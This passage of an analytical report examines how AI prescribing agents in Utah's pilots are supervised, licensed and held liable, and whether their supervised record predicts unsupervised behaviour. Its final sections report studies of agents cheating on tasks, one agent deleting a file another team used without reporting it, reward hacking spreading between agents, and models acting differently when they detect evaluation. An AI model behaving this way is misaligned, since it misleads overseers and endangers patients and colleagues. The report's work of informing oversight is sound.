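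The office would have done better to require the record for drugs that depend on test results and only encourage it for the rest. Its separate proposals for particular drugs partly do this. It wanted to limit the first renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel to 30 days, with screening for bleeding before every renewal, a physician visit at about 90 days, and a physician's review twice a year after that. It also wanted to stop the AI from renewing short courses of steroids and to require regular visits for patients on long-term prednisone. By the time it presented to the board, the office was listing better requirements for records and continuity of care among its changes to the pilot.

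The recommendation does have one clear advantage for research, since Doctronic has to ask patients why they decline to share their records. The state should therefore learn whether these patients worry about privacy, have no previous doctor or run into technical problems.

### Psychiatric drugs, acne and pelvic floor therapy

Utah's second prescribing agreement set pass marks, which fixed the biggest flaw in the first. Legion Health signed it in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The company's AI renews only maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants. It can't renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics, and it must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

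According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of the two agreements, physicians must approve Legion's first 250 requests before the prescriptions are issued, and their decisions must match the AI's more than 98% of the time. They then review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions are issued, and the match rate must exceed 99% before monthly sampling begins.

To pass the first stage, Legion's AI can disagree with physicians on at most four of 250 requests. If its true agreement rate were 99%, it would pass about 89% of the time, and at 97%, about one time in eight. At 91%, the rate for Doctronic's recommended renewals, it would have almost no chance. The test of agreement is demanding, but physicians who want the product to succeed could make it much easier.

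*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that Utah added three more pilots in October 2026. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise and care plans for women. Neither had begun by October 8. The third pilot, from Nolla Health, goes further than earlier pilots because its AI writes initial prescriptions, for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

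Nolla's system works from photos of the face and structured questions, and can choose only from creams and gels approved in advance. It must refuse or hand over patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Diagnosing a new patient is harder than renewing an existing prescription, but a poor choice of acne cream will rarely injure anyone, so acne is a sensible place to start.

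The published accounts of Nolla's supervision differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician approving each prescription for the first 100 patients, daily reviews of prescriptions already issued for the next 500 patients, and weekly reviews of a sample after that. The AI office's FAQ describes approval by two independent physicians in the first stage, then weekly reviews, then monthly reviews of at least 10%. To leave the first stage, a pilot must handle hundreds of cases with at least 95% concordance and without missing any warning sign that requires a handover.

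| Pilot | Approval before issue | Published pass mark for leaving that stage | Review after issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original contract | 250 patients | None | All renewals for 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
| Doctronic, revised | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | None, but the state must approve | No published change |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | Over 98% agreement | 1,000 requests with over 99% agreement, then a monthly sample |
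| Nolla Health | 100 patients | At least 95% agreement and no missed warning signs | 500 patients, then a regular sample |

Nolla reports that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, which is above the 95% it needed to pass. If that threshold applied to the first 100 patients, an AI with a true agreement rate of 91% would still pass about one time in ten. The rule against missing warning signs is probably more useful, because missing one pregnancy matters more than several disagreements about which cream to use.

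The newer pilots also handle harm better. Companies must report a severe adverse event or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The AI then automatically loses its independent authority, and physicians go back to approving everything. Doctronic's original contract requires the company to report adverse outcomes it becomes aware of, but leaves the response to the state.

Outside evaluators also have a larger role. According to the FAQ, auditing firms and academic health organisations examine decision records and try to break the safeguards, and outside evaluators will also vet new proposals. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. But Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is also on the team of physicians overseeing its pilot. The evaluators can check the company's reports,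 but some judgements in those reports still come from people with a stake in the result.

### How the phases compare with surgical review

Utah's three phases follow the same order as a surgeon's early career at a new hospital, but the amount and type of evidence differ.

| Doctronic's phase | Closest surgical equivalent | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves every renewal | Focused evaluation, with the evaluator's agreement needed before each case | The reviewer sees the AI's account of the patient, not the patient |
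| Physicians review every renewal afterwards | Focused evaluation from records | It covers every case instead of a handful |
| Physicians review 5–10% each month | Ongoing evaluation | It mainly checks decisions, while surgeons also have complication rates |

Utah reviews far more cases than the three or so that American hospitals typically proctor for robotic surgery. If Doctronic's AI issued 1,000 renewals a month in phase 3, physicians would review 50 to 100 of them. But an AI that handles more cases can also make more mistakes. If ten of those 1,000 renewals were wrong, physicians reviewing a random 5% would see none of the ten about 60% of the time, and physicians reviewing a random 10% would see none about 35% of the time. They would learn more by reviewing all the renewals for blood thinners and fewer of those for vitamins.

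Hospitals must carry out a focused evaluation for every new privilege, whereas Doctronic's original contract treated 192 drugs as a single privilege. Advancing by medication group brings the pilot much closer to surgical practice. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs, including the GLP-1 drugs used for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. A hospital would evaluate that addition as a new privilege, and Utah should do the same.

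The largest gap is in measuring outcomes. In phase 1, Utah has mostly counted agreements, whereas a hospital can count a surgeon's infections, repeat operations and deaths, though it often has too few cases to interpret them. The contract doesn't schedule an annual review of clinical outcomes until phase 3, and the AI office acknowledged in its spring update that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Even 1,250 clean cases would leave rare harms undetected. Many of the relevant harms, such as slow kidney damage from a drug that someone should have stopped, would be found only if somebody looked for them months later.

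Supporters expect large benefits. The policy memo cites an estimate that associates not taking medicines as prescribed with about 125,000 American deaths a year, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting a prescription. He includes cost among those obstacles, which a quick renewal doesn't remove. Drug Topics (2026) also notes that patients must go online and photograph a label, so the service may not reach people who are uncomfortable with technology or who learn at the pharmacy counter that they have no refills left.

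The pilot can show that patients want the service and that the AI usually follows the rules. It can also show which drugs cause disagreements and how often missing records cause problems. Without a comparison group, however, it can't show whether the service helps people take their medicines more reliably. People who sign up may be more organised than other patients, or may have just lost their doctor, and according to the memo, nobody knows the direction of this bias. Utah could measure the service's effect by randomly offering some eligible patients the AI and others a free renewal by a telehealth physician, then comparing refills, lab results and hospital visits six months later.

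## Who should license an AI agent, and who answers for harm?

Utah's contracts suspend the licensing rules for one company at a time, so they don't settle who should license AI agents in the long run. A surgeon answers to the state that licenses her, to the hospital that grants her privileges, and to injured patients, who can sue her personally. Even if the medical board takes two years to investigate a complaint, the hospital can stop her from operating right away. The main proposals for AI agents divide these responsibilities differently, and some leave part of them unassigned.

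### Examinations and a residency for AI

In November 2025, Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and three co-authors proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that the United States license clinical AI much as it licenses clinicians. According to a summary by Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, they argue that the Food and Drug Administration's review process for medical devices works best for software that one manufacturer builds for one narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. But a generative AI product can do many tasks. One company may have built the underlying model, another adapted it and others supplied plug-ins, so nobody is clearly accountable for the whole.

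Under their plan, an AI would go through five steps:

1. It passes technical tests of defined skills, the equivalent of national board examinations.
2. It works under supervision at a nationally accredited "implementation centre", the equivalent of a residency.
3. It receives a licence that specifies its functions, the patients it may serve and how independently it may act.
4. Each health system's AI committee decides which of those functions to allow locally, monitors the results and can switch the AI off.
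5. Every year it repeats an updated set of tests, and a licensing board reviews its clinical performance.

Ideally, a new federal board would run the system. The FDA would still assess products before they reached the market, so that developers didn't have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle discipline, with penalties including probation, required changes to the model, and suspension or loss of the license. A public database would list disciplined models.

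The plan sensibly keeps the licence separate from local permission. A hospital whose records often omit drug allergies could refuse to let a licensed AI prescribe until the hospital fixed its records. The examinations are probably the weakest part. Doctronic's urgent-care study poorly predicted how often physicians would agree with its renewals, and examination questions would resemble the real work even less. The residency would give better evidence, but the outline doesn't set a number of supervised cases or a pass mark.

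A second group, led by the researcher Bergman, wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department. Both groups accept that licensing AI would require new federal capabilities, according to Penn LDI. Meanwhile, states are considering more than 250 bills on AI in health care.

### A licence for the company

The best-known state proposal, a model bill from the Cicero Institute, would license the company that runs the AI. The institute is a policy group started by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. At the bill's highest level of autonomy, a licensed company's AI could diagnose and prescribe without a human approving each case.

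Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac, describes version 2.1, which Cicero posted on September 25. Under this version, a new company gets a provisional licence for two years. It moves to a full licence when its AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state doesn't decide on an application within 90 days, the company automatically gets a provisional licence.

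Version 2.0 of the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) limits the automatic licence. The state's 90 days begin only when the application is complete, and the state gets another 30 if the company's data collection needs a full ethical review. The automatic licence lasts at most 90 days. To get it, the company must have someone on its staff swear, under penalty of perjury, that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting.

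Even so, this is more generous than the rules for surgeons, whose temporary privileges need a hospital's approval. The bill allows, but doesn't oblige, the state to make physicians review a set number of the AI's decisions. So an AI licensed because an office was short of staff could start with no physician checking its work. A safer default would let the company begin on time, but with a physician approving every decision until the state caught up.

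The two years aren't a firm minimum either, because a company can apply for early promotion. Version 2.0 requires the AI to match "human benchmarks" but doesn't define them. The newer wording is closer to the courts' negligence test, so it sets promotion at about the level below which a clinician would be committing malpractice. Courts apply that test to one patient at a time, but a regulator would have to turn it into rates of error and harm. For rare harms, the regulator would need thousands of reviewed cases to show that the AI met those rates.

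The bill also gives some of the sickest patients early access. During the provisional period, the state may limit where the AI works and how many patients it treats. But those limits don't apply to consenting patients with a terminal illness, several chronic conditions or no timely access to a suitable clinician, if a physician refers them or attests to their need. These patients may have the most to gain, but they are also the hardest to treat safely, and surgeons normally start a new operation on easier cases. The state could still restrict the AI to certain diseases or require physician review.

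Regulators would find it hard to tighten the rules later. Any general rule that materially restricts these companies would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board, so any four members could block a safety rule. It would also need written findings that it was the least restrictive way to address a proven risk. Four of the board's seats go to licensed clinicians, four to experts in fields such as AI and health technology, and one to the public. The state could still discipline an individual company without a board vote.

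Cicero argues that shortages of clinicians already harm patients, and that people will use unregulated AI if states don't offer a licence. That is a good argument for creating a licence, but not for making it so hard to restrict.

Nonalgorithmic reports that legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 and that neither passed. The Iowa Legislature's text had the same type of licensed company but was stricter about AI that only gives advice. The clinician or patient was expected to review the AI's suggestions "for each patient encounter". Version 2.0 drops those words and exempts advice on preventive care and non-critical conditions from licensing. The bill may well return in 2027. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted a version called the *Clinical AI Services Act* as a draft for its members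 to debate.

| Job | For a surgeon | Pennsylvania proposal | Cicero bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | State medical board | New federal board, with the FDA assessing products first | State licensing division |
| Supervised practice | Residency, then proctoring | Pilot at an accredited centre | Provisional licence; physician review is optional |
| Local permission | Hospital | Health system's AI committee | None needed for a fully autonomous service |
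| Liability for harm | Surgeon, sometimes the hospital | Clinician and institution at first, the developer as autonomy grows | Licensed company, with a cap on some damages during the provisional period |

### Physicians and the FDA

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, opposes licensing AI as a physician. In March, a resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) proposed model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In June, the AMA adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the AMA's page on the policy it announced in November 2026, answers "Not AI". Its press release describes "a clear line" between AI as a tool to support health care and the practice of medicine.

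The AMA's October framework for AI agents is less restrictive. As quoted by Nonalgorithmic, it says clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". A footnote defines licensure as permission for an AI "to operate in a defined clinical capacity", not a licence to practise medicine.

In hospital terms, the AMA would let an AI hold something like a privilege but never a licence. That works while a physician reviews the AI's decisions, because her licence supports the privilege. What her licence adds is less clear once the AI makes thousands of decisions she never sees. Physicians have a financial interest in keeping AI companies out of their market, as Cicero's bill suggests, and the companies have at least as large an interest in getting in.

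The FDA regulates drugs and devices, while the states regulate the practice of medicine. In robotic surgery, the FDA clears the robot and the state licenses the surgeon. But an AI that prescribes by itself is both the product and the practitioner, so both the FDA and the states can claim authority over it.

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces how the FDA's guidance has changed. In a January 2025 draft, the FDA recognised that AI devices play a range of roles in decisions, but assumed that a human would interpret the output and make the final choice. Its January 2026 guidance put autonomous agents under FDA regulation. When LaRocco and colleagues wrote, the FDA had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service.

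Utah went ahead anyway. According to Penn LDI, the state's use of Doctronic's AI meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance, but the agency had not commented publicly on the pilot when that article was published. Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing falls under the state's power to regulate medical practice. The Cicero bill similarly declares autonomous clinical AI to be a professional service rather than a federally regulated device. A state can't decide that by itself, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. A company with only a state licence would therefore depend partly on the FDA's continued restraint.

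Congress could settle the matter. H.R. 238, introduced in January 2025, would let AI qualify as "a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs" and give both the states and the FDA a role in authorising it. In October 2026 the AMA called for the FDA to oversee generative AI in medicine according to its risk.

### The case against gatekeepers

Some critics want neither regulators nor doctors in charge, but a 2026 commentary in *JAMA Surgery* argued that surgeons must lead the governance of AI in the operating room, partly because existing rules don't define "human oversight" for decisions made in seconds. The question is becoming practical. In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University described a system that clipped and cut the duct and artery of pig gallbladders outside the body.

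In *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Singer (2026) replies that this would replace one set of insiders with another. Singer points out that doctors have long used licensing laws to limit competition from nurse practitioners, often with little evidence that patients benefit. Singer would rely on patients' choices, honest disclosure of results, competing private certifiers and clear liability. Manufacturers would answer for defects in their systems, and clinicians for the decisions they control.

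Singer is right about the incentives, and "liability should follow control" is a good rule. But patients can't weigh a risk that nobody has measured. Published death rates rarely reveal a poor surgeon, and patients choosing between two new AI systems would know even less. Private certifiers might help, but one paid by developers would face the same temptation as a proctor paid by a robot's manufacturer. Lawsuits also come after the injury, and only if someone connects the injury to the AI.

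### Could negligent credentialing reach an AI?

A hospital can be liable for its own carelessness in choosing a surgeon. Many US states recognise this claim, called negligent credentialing. In Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital (1981), Wisconsin's supreme court upheld a verdict against a hospital that had appointed a surgeon without checking his application. Other hospitals had denied or restricted his privileges, and a few enquiries would have revealed this. The patient usually has to prove that the hospital was careless, that it would not have appointed the surgeon if it had checked properly, and that the surgeon's own negligence caused the injury.

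The last requirement is hard to apply to an AI, because software isn't a legal person and can't be negligent. A court could instead ask whether the AI's decision fell below what a competent clinician would have done. A patient could also avoid the problem by suing the hospital for ordinary negligence, since hospitals already have a duty to take reasonable care in choosing and maintaining equipment. Either way, much would depend on what the hospital checked before letting the AI treat patients.

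*Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, suggests that a careful hospital should check both how often an AI makes mistakes and what kind it makes, because an AI can be confidently wrong in ways that are harder to predict than a person's errors. The paper also warns that separate departments may buy AI systems without anyone seeing the risks across the whole hospital. If manufacturers must warn hospitals as well as surgeons, as the court held in Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, a hospital would have more information and less excuse for ignoring it.

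The Joint Commission now offers hospitals a certification in the responsible use of AI. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the certification assesses whether the organisation's governance is sound and doesn't evaluate individual products. A certificate would therefore be weak evidence that a hospital had chosen a particular AI carefully.

Local privileges like those the Pennsylvania group proposes would make such lawsuits easier to understand. A committee would have approved the AI for a named function on a known date, and a patient's lawyer could ask what evidence the committee had. The lawyer might not be able to see the committee's file, though, because many states keep hospitals' peer-review records out of court.

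The larger gap is outside hospitals. A patient who renews a prescription through a chatbot at home may have no hospital to sue, and the state that let the AI practise is usually immune from lawsuits over licensing decisions. Suing a hospital is also harder in Utah, where the supreme court recognised negligent credentialing as a claim in 2010 and the legislature abolished it the following year. A patient harmed by a prescribing AI that a Utah hospital carelessly adopted would probably have to sue on other grounds.

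### Whom clinicians would blame

LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians authorised to prescribe. Three-quarters were physicians and most of the others were nurse practitioners. Few supported AI that prescribes without a clinician's sign-off. For low-risk refills, 23.5% supported it for patients who were not medically complex and 14% for patients who were. Support was 5% or lower for high-risk refills and for all new prescriptions.

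About two-thirds of respondents (67.4%) would not permit AI prescribing unless the system could reliably stop and call a clinician when its confidence was low. Only 5.3% thought the AI company should be mainly responsible for setting that confidence threshold.

The survey then described a patient who had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had newly prescribed. Respondents rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. The five were the AI's developer, the regulator that cleared it, the health system that used it, the patient's clinician and the patient. There were four versions of the story:

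| AI's confidence | What the AI did | How respondents assigned responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Prescribed without telling the clinician | Organisations more than individuals |
| High | Prescribed without telling the clinician | Organisations more than individuals; the developer 0.29 points higher than at low confidence |
| Low | Consulted the clinician, who agreed | Organisations more than individuals, but by the smallest margin |
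| High | Consulted the clinician, who agreed | Organisations more than individuals; the clinician 0.16 points lower than at low confidence |

Respondents blamed the patient least in every version, even though they knew the patient had consented to the AI. These clinicians would probably not accept companies using consent forms to shift the risk to patients.

The evidence is thin for LaRocco and colleagues' conclusion that clinicians accept more liability when they can review the case and the AI communicates its uncertainty. The difference was only 0.16 on a six-point scale, and the AI communicated its confidence in both versions compared, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of communication. The versions without consultation can't isolate it either, because they differed in several ways at once.

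Most respondents also came from a single university-associated hospital system, and people with strong objections may have been more likely to answer. Clinicians have an obvious reason to prefer that organisations pay. One wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated." The survey is therefore better evidence of what clinicians would agree to than of what would be fair. But a state that wants physicians to supervise AI needs their agreement, and careful physicians may decline if they expect to be blamed for decisions they had no time to check.

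The Pennsylvania proposal would keep the supervising clinician and the institution liable while an AI has a restricted licence or performs high-risk functions, then move liability to the developer as the AI gains autonomy. Keeping the clinician liable is too hard on a supervisor who has two minutes per case. The AMA's liability brief, which Nonalgorithmic summarises, has a better test, which assigns responsibility by each party's authority, information and ability to prevent the harm. Developers would answer for the design, health systems for where and how they use the AI, and physicians for judgements they could meaningfully make. Under this test, a physician should share the blame for a dangerous renewal if they approved it after reading a clear warning, but not if their name merely appears on the prescription.

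### Can anyone punish an AI agent?

A common objection to licensing AI is that discipline wouldn't affect it. A surgeon who loses her licence loses her income and her standing among colleagues, and she may have to face the family of a patient she injured. Nonalgorithmic makes a version of this argument against the Cicero bill. A physician's licence binds a person whom others can question and discipline, while the bill's licence binds a company. The only physician the bill requires is the company's medical director, and it shields that person from automatic professional liability for what the AI does.

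The usual reply is that a state can punish the people who build and use the AI. It can fine a developer or revoke its licence, and patients can sue. Two federal proposals would make suing easier, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers for design defects and failure to warn. A discussion draft from March 2026 would treat an organisation that substantially modifies an AI as a developer, and could make it and the original developer each liable for the full damages if both contributed to the harm. A hospital that retrained a prescribing model on its own records might fall under that rule.

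Whether the reply is a good one depends on what the punishment is for. If the aim is to stop further harm, an AI is easier to discipline than a surgeon, because a developer can withdraw a faulty version from every clinic within hours without ending anyone's career. But a state may hesitate to suspend a service that 100,000 patients rely on for their prescriptions. The Cicero bill requires companies to have wind-down plans for this reason, and any licensing scheme should require them too. The public record of discipline should also name the company, the underlying model and the version. Otherwise a new company could relaunch a banned model, or a banned company could return with a new one.

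A start-up can't pay more in compensation than its assets and insurance allow, so the bill is right to require malpractice cover and bonding. But it is wrong to cap damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period. The least is known about the AI then, so patients would have the least right to compensation when they take the most risk.

The objection is strongest on deterrence. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 seriously harms a patient, costing the patient $500,000, and one injured patient in 20 wins full compensation. The harm averages $50 per renewal, but the company pays an average of only $2.50. An extra $10 check on each renewal that prevented all the harm would be well worth having, but the company would lose money by adding it. The same gap exists for surgeons, since many injured patients never sue, though professional pride and fear of disgrace partly make up for it.

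A surgeon's conscience sometimes prompts action sooner than any formal review would, as it did when the heart surgeon Marc de Leval sought help during a run of deaths among his patients. But conscience isn't reliable, and it wasn't enough at Bristol. Fear of disgrace can also lead surgeons to hide their mistakes.

An AI agent's developer therefore has to make a deliberate effort to find harm, which a worried surgeon might do unprompted. The licence could require the company to check the AI's patients for harm and report what it finds, with large penalties for hiding it. It could also name an executive with the power to switch the AI off. That person would be liable for ignoring clear evidence of danger and, like a surgeon, could lose their career over a bad decision.

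## Does an agent's supervised record predict what it does alone?

Any scheme that licenses AI agents relies on the assumption that they will keep acting as they did under supervision. Surgical proctoring relies on the same assumption, which is usually fair because a surgeon who finishes her proctored cases in March still has the same hands, training and habits in June. An agent can change much faster, and its record can mislead reviewers even if the agent hasn't changed.

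### Is it still the same agent?

A hospital checks a surgeon's photo ID to make sure she is the person named in the documents. An agent's name is much weaker evidence of identity. An agent consists of a model, a prompt (the model's written instructions), and the tools and data it can use. A company can replace any of these overnight without renaming the product.

Models from the same developer can behave very differently. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In one case described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The figures in the table come from the tracker and Faisal's article,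 and each is an average over 25 scenarios.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

If a clinic reviewed an agent that ran on Gemini 4 Neon and then switched it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the review would describe a different agent from the one in use. The test didn't involve prescribing, so these figures aren't rates of medical error. They do show that knowing the developer does little to predict how a particular model will behave. The Anthropic figures also show that a newer model can be much better than the one it replaces, so a rule that kept clinics on the version they first reviewed could leave patients with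 the worse one.

Changing an agent's prompt can affect its behavior as much as changing its model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But four of the models cheated more under stricter instructions. The total of 1,518 runs implies that each model tried each task only once per set of instructions, so chance could explain those four increases, but the overall fall is too large to be due to chance.

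Surgeons change too, but less abruptly than agents. When a surgeon moves from laparoscopic to robotic hernia repair, the hospital requires a separate privilege for the robot, but most of what it knows about her still applies, including how well she decides who needs the operation. An update to one part of an agent may damage its other abilities.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA already has a way to handle some updates to AI medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, it describes certain changes in advance, and the FDA reviews them along with the original device. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains the plan's three parts:

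- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The *modification protocol* explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and release it, and sets the results that each change must achieve.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others.

The manufacturer can then make a listed change without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol and the change passes its tests. The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster if accuracy stays above a set level. The manufacturer can release a new version that is 20% faster and equally accurate without applying again. But it has to apply again to use the system with a different dose of the drug, because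 the plan didn't include that change.

The FDA also wants the impact assessment to compare each modified version with the unmodified version. This is a good rule for agents. If five updates each lowered accuracy by two percentage points, each might pass a comparison with the version before it, even though the agent had lost ten points in all.

An update to Fibresolve shows how such a comparison works. Fibresolve is software that helps doctors use CT scans to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the authorised version with its successor on the same 300 past patients. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the old one when this information is missing. The two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients,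 so they differed on ten. The published percentages imply that the new version was right about eight of those ten.

The team included researchers from Fibresolve's manufacturer, but an outsider with the same scans could repeat the test. The test's pass mark is more questionable, because the plan allowed a loss of up to ten percentage points when the original version had found only 41% of the patients with the disease. A loss of eight points, within that limit, would mean missing about a fifth of the patients the original found. The new version found slightly more patients with the disease, though the difference could be due to chance.

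Change control plans suit small, predictable updates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 reported having one. The FDA didn't issue its final guidance until December of that year, so use may have grown since. A more lasting problem is that the manufacturer has to foresee the change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a plan to add the same mechanism to EU device rules, notes that developers of innovative AI often can't.

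Replacing an agent's underlying model with the next generation would fit poorly in such a plan. The FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and a new general-purpose model may alter everything the agent does. A hospital should therefore treat the updated agent as a new practitioner. The hospital may not learn of the update if the agent's vendor rents the model from another company, so the contract should require notice of every change to the model, prompt or tools. The agent's log should also record which version made each decision.

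### Different patients

Fibresolve also shows how much a record can depend on which cases it covers. The software found 67% of the patients with the disease in the data its developers used to validate the original version, but 41% of those with the disease among the 300 patients from two American centres. Its accuracy on patients without the disease fell only slightly, from 90% to 86.6%.

Much of the fall probably came from the scans. Fibresolve works best on scans that divide the lungs into thin slices. On diagnostic scans of that type, it found 22 of 40 patients with the disease, or 55%. Judging by the totals, it found only 12 of the other 43. The remaining gap between 67% and 55% could be chance, because the 55% comes from just 40 patients. The software did worst in patients whose lungs still worked well, finding 11.8% of those with the disease, and the new version did no better in this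 group. Even if its average were respectable, the software would give very little help to a hospital that wanted to catch the disease early.

The same thing can happen to a prescribing agent without any change to its software. Suppose it makes errors in 1% of simple renewals and 10% of renewals for patients with kidney disease. If a tenth of its supervised patients have kidney disease, its overall error rate is 1.9%. At a clinic where half the patients have kidney disease, the rate would be 5.5%. A reviewer could have predicted this increase only by recording results separately for each group.

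Surgeons' early records have the same weakness, because surgeons often start with selected patients, as Dutch surgeons did in robotic pancreas surgery. Hospitals partly address this by requiring local evidence from every new surgeon, however good her record elsewhere. An agent that moves to a new clinic should meet the same requirement.

An agent's patients can also change while it stays in the same clinic. In *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues describe how AI performance drifts as patient populations and clinical routines change, and say that regulations give too little direction on how to detect this. A clinic can start by tracking which kinds of patients use the agent. If the share with kidney disease doubles in a month, the clinic can immediately review the agent's work more often, before anyone knows whether it has made more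 mistakes. This won't help with a type of patient the agent has never treated under supervision, so those cases should go to a physician until the agent has a record with them.

### Thousands of copies, one set of faults

A company can run thousands of copies of an agent and collect 250 reviewed cases in a morning. These cases contain less information than 250 cases from many different physicians, because every copy has the same faults. If one copy misapplies the guideline for a drug, the others probably will too.

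Statisticians measure this kind of similarity with a *within-group correlation*. Here a group might be all the renewals for one drug. A correlation of 0 means that a mistake in one case tells a reviewer nothing about the others in its group, and a correlation of 1 means that they all go right or all go wrong together. With *n* cases in equal groups of *m* and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent cases that would give the same information is

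n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 250 cases in ten groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives 250 / (1 + 24 × 0.1) = 250 / 3.4, or about 74 independent cases. Even this small correlation removes more than two-thirds of the evidence. The last column below shows the resulting upper limit on the error rate after a run with no errors. These limits are approximate because the formula describes the precision of an average, and a record without errors is an extreme case.

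| Correlation within each drug | Equivalent number of independent cases | Approximate 95% upper limit after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 202 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 74 | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Reviewing more cases of the same kind barely helps. If physicians checked 25,000 renewals instead of 250, all for the same ten drugs, a correlation of 0.1 would leave them with the equivalent of about 100 independent cases. Spreading the original 250 renewals over 50 drugs, with five for each, would give them the equivalent of about 179. A case threshold for agents should therefore specify how many cases are needed and how varied they must be.

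The right correlation for a prescribing agent is unknown, and 0.1 is only an illustration. Reviewers could estimate it from an earlier version's mistakes or from tests on deliberately difficult cases, but not from a clean record, because they need to see some errors to tell whether errors cluster.

One surgeon's cases are also related, because if she misunderstands a piece of anatomy, she may injure several patients in the same way. But she operates on one patient at a time, and the surgeon in the next room probably has different weaknesses. A fault in an agent can affect every clinic that uses it on the same day. But the developer can also correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with a hundred surgeons who learned a bad technique on the same course.

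Copies that communicate can also spread bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that had counted as a success, 94% cheated, including agents that rarely did so alone. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. The habit also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

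In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An agent's good record when working alone is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a team. If agents will share messages or notes at work, reviewers should supervise the whole team while it shares them. They should also remove rejected decisions from the shared notes, since labelling them "rejected" doesn't stop other agents from copying them.

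### Acting differently under observation

Since 2025, AI developers and public testing institutes have reported that models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognises evaluations and deliberately underperforms. Underperformance matters most when testing for dangerous abilities, but in proctored autonomy the greater worry is that an agent will follow the rules more closely during the review than after it.

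An agent can behave differently after supervision ends without planning to deceive anyone, simply because its inputs have changed. In Kouremetis's experiment, changing only the instructions cut cheating by about three-quarters. If a company tells the agent in its trial prompt that a physician will check every renewal, and somebody deletes that sentence when the trial ends, the agent may behave differently.

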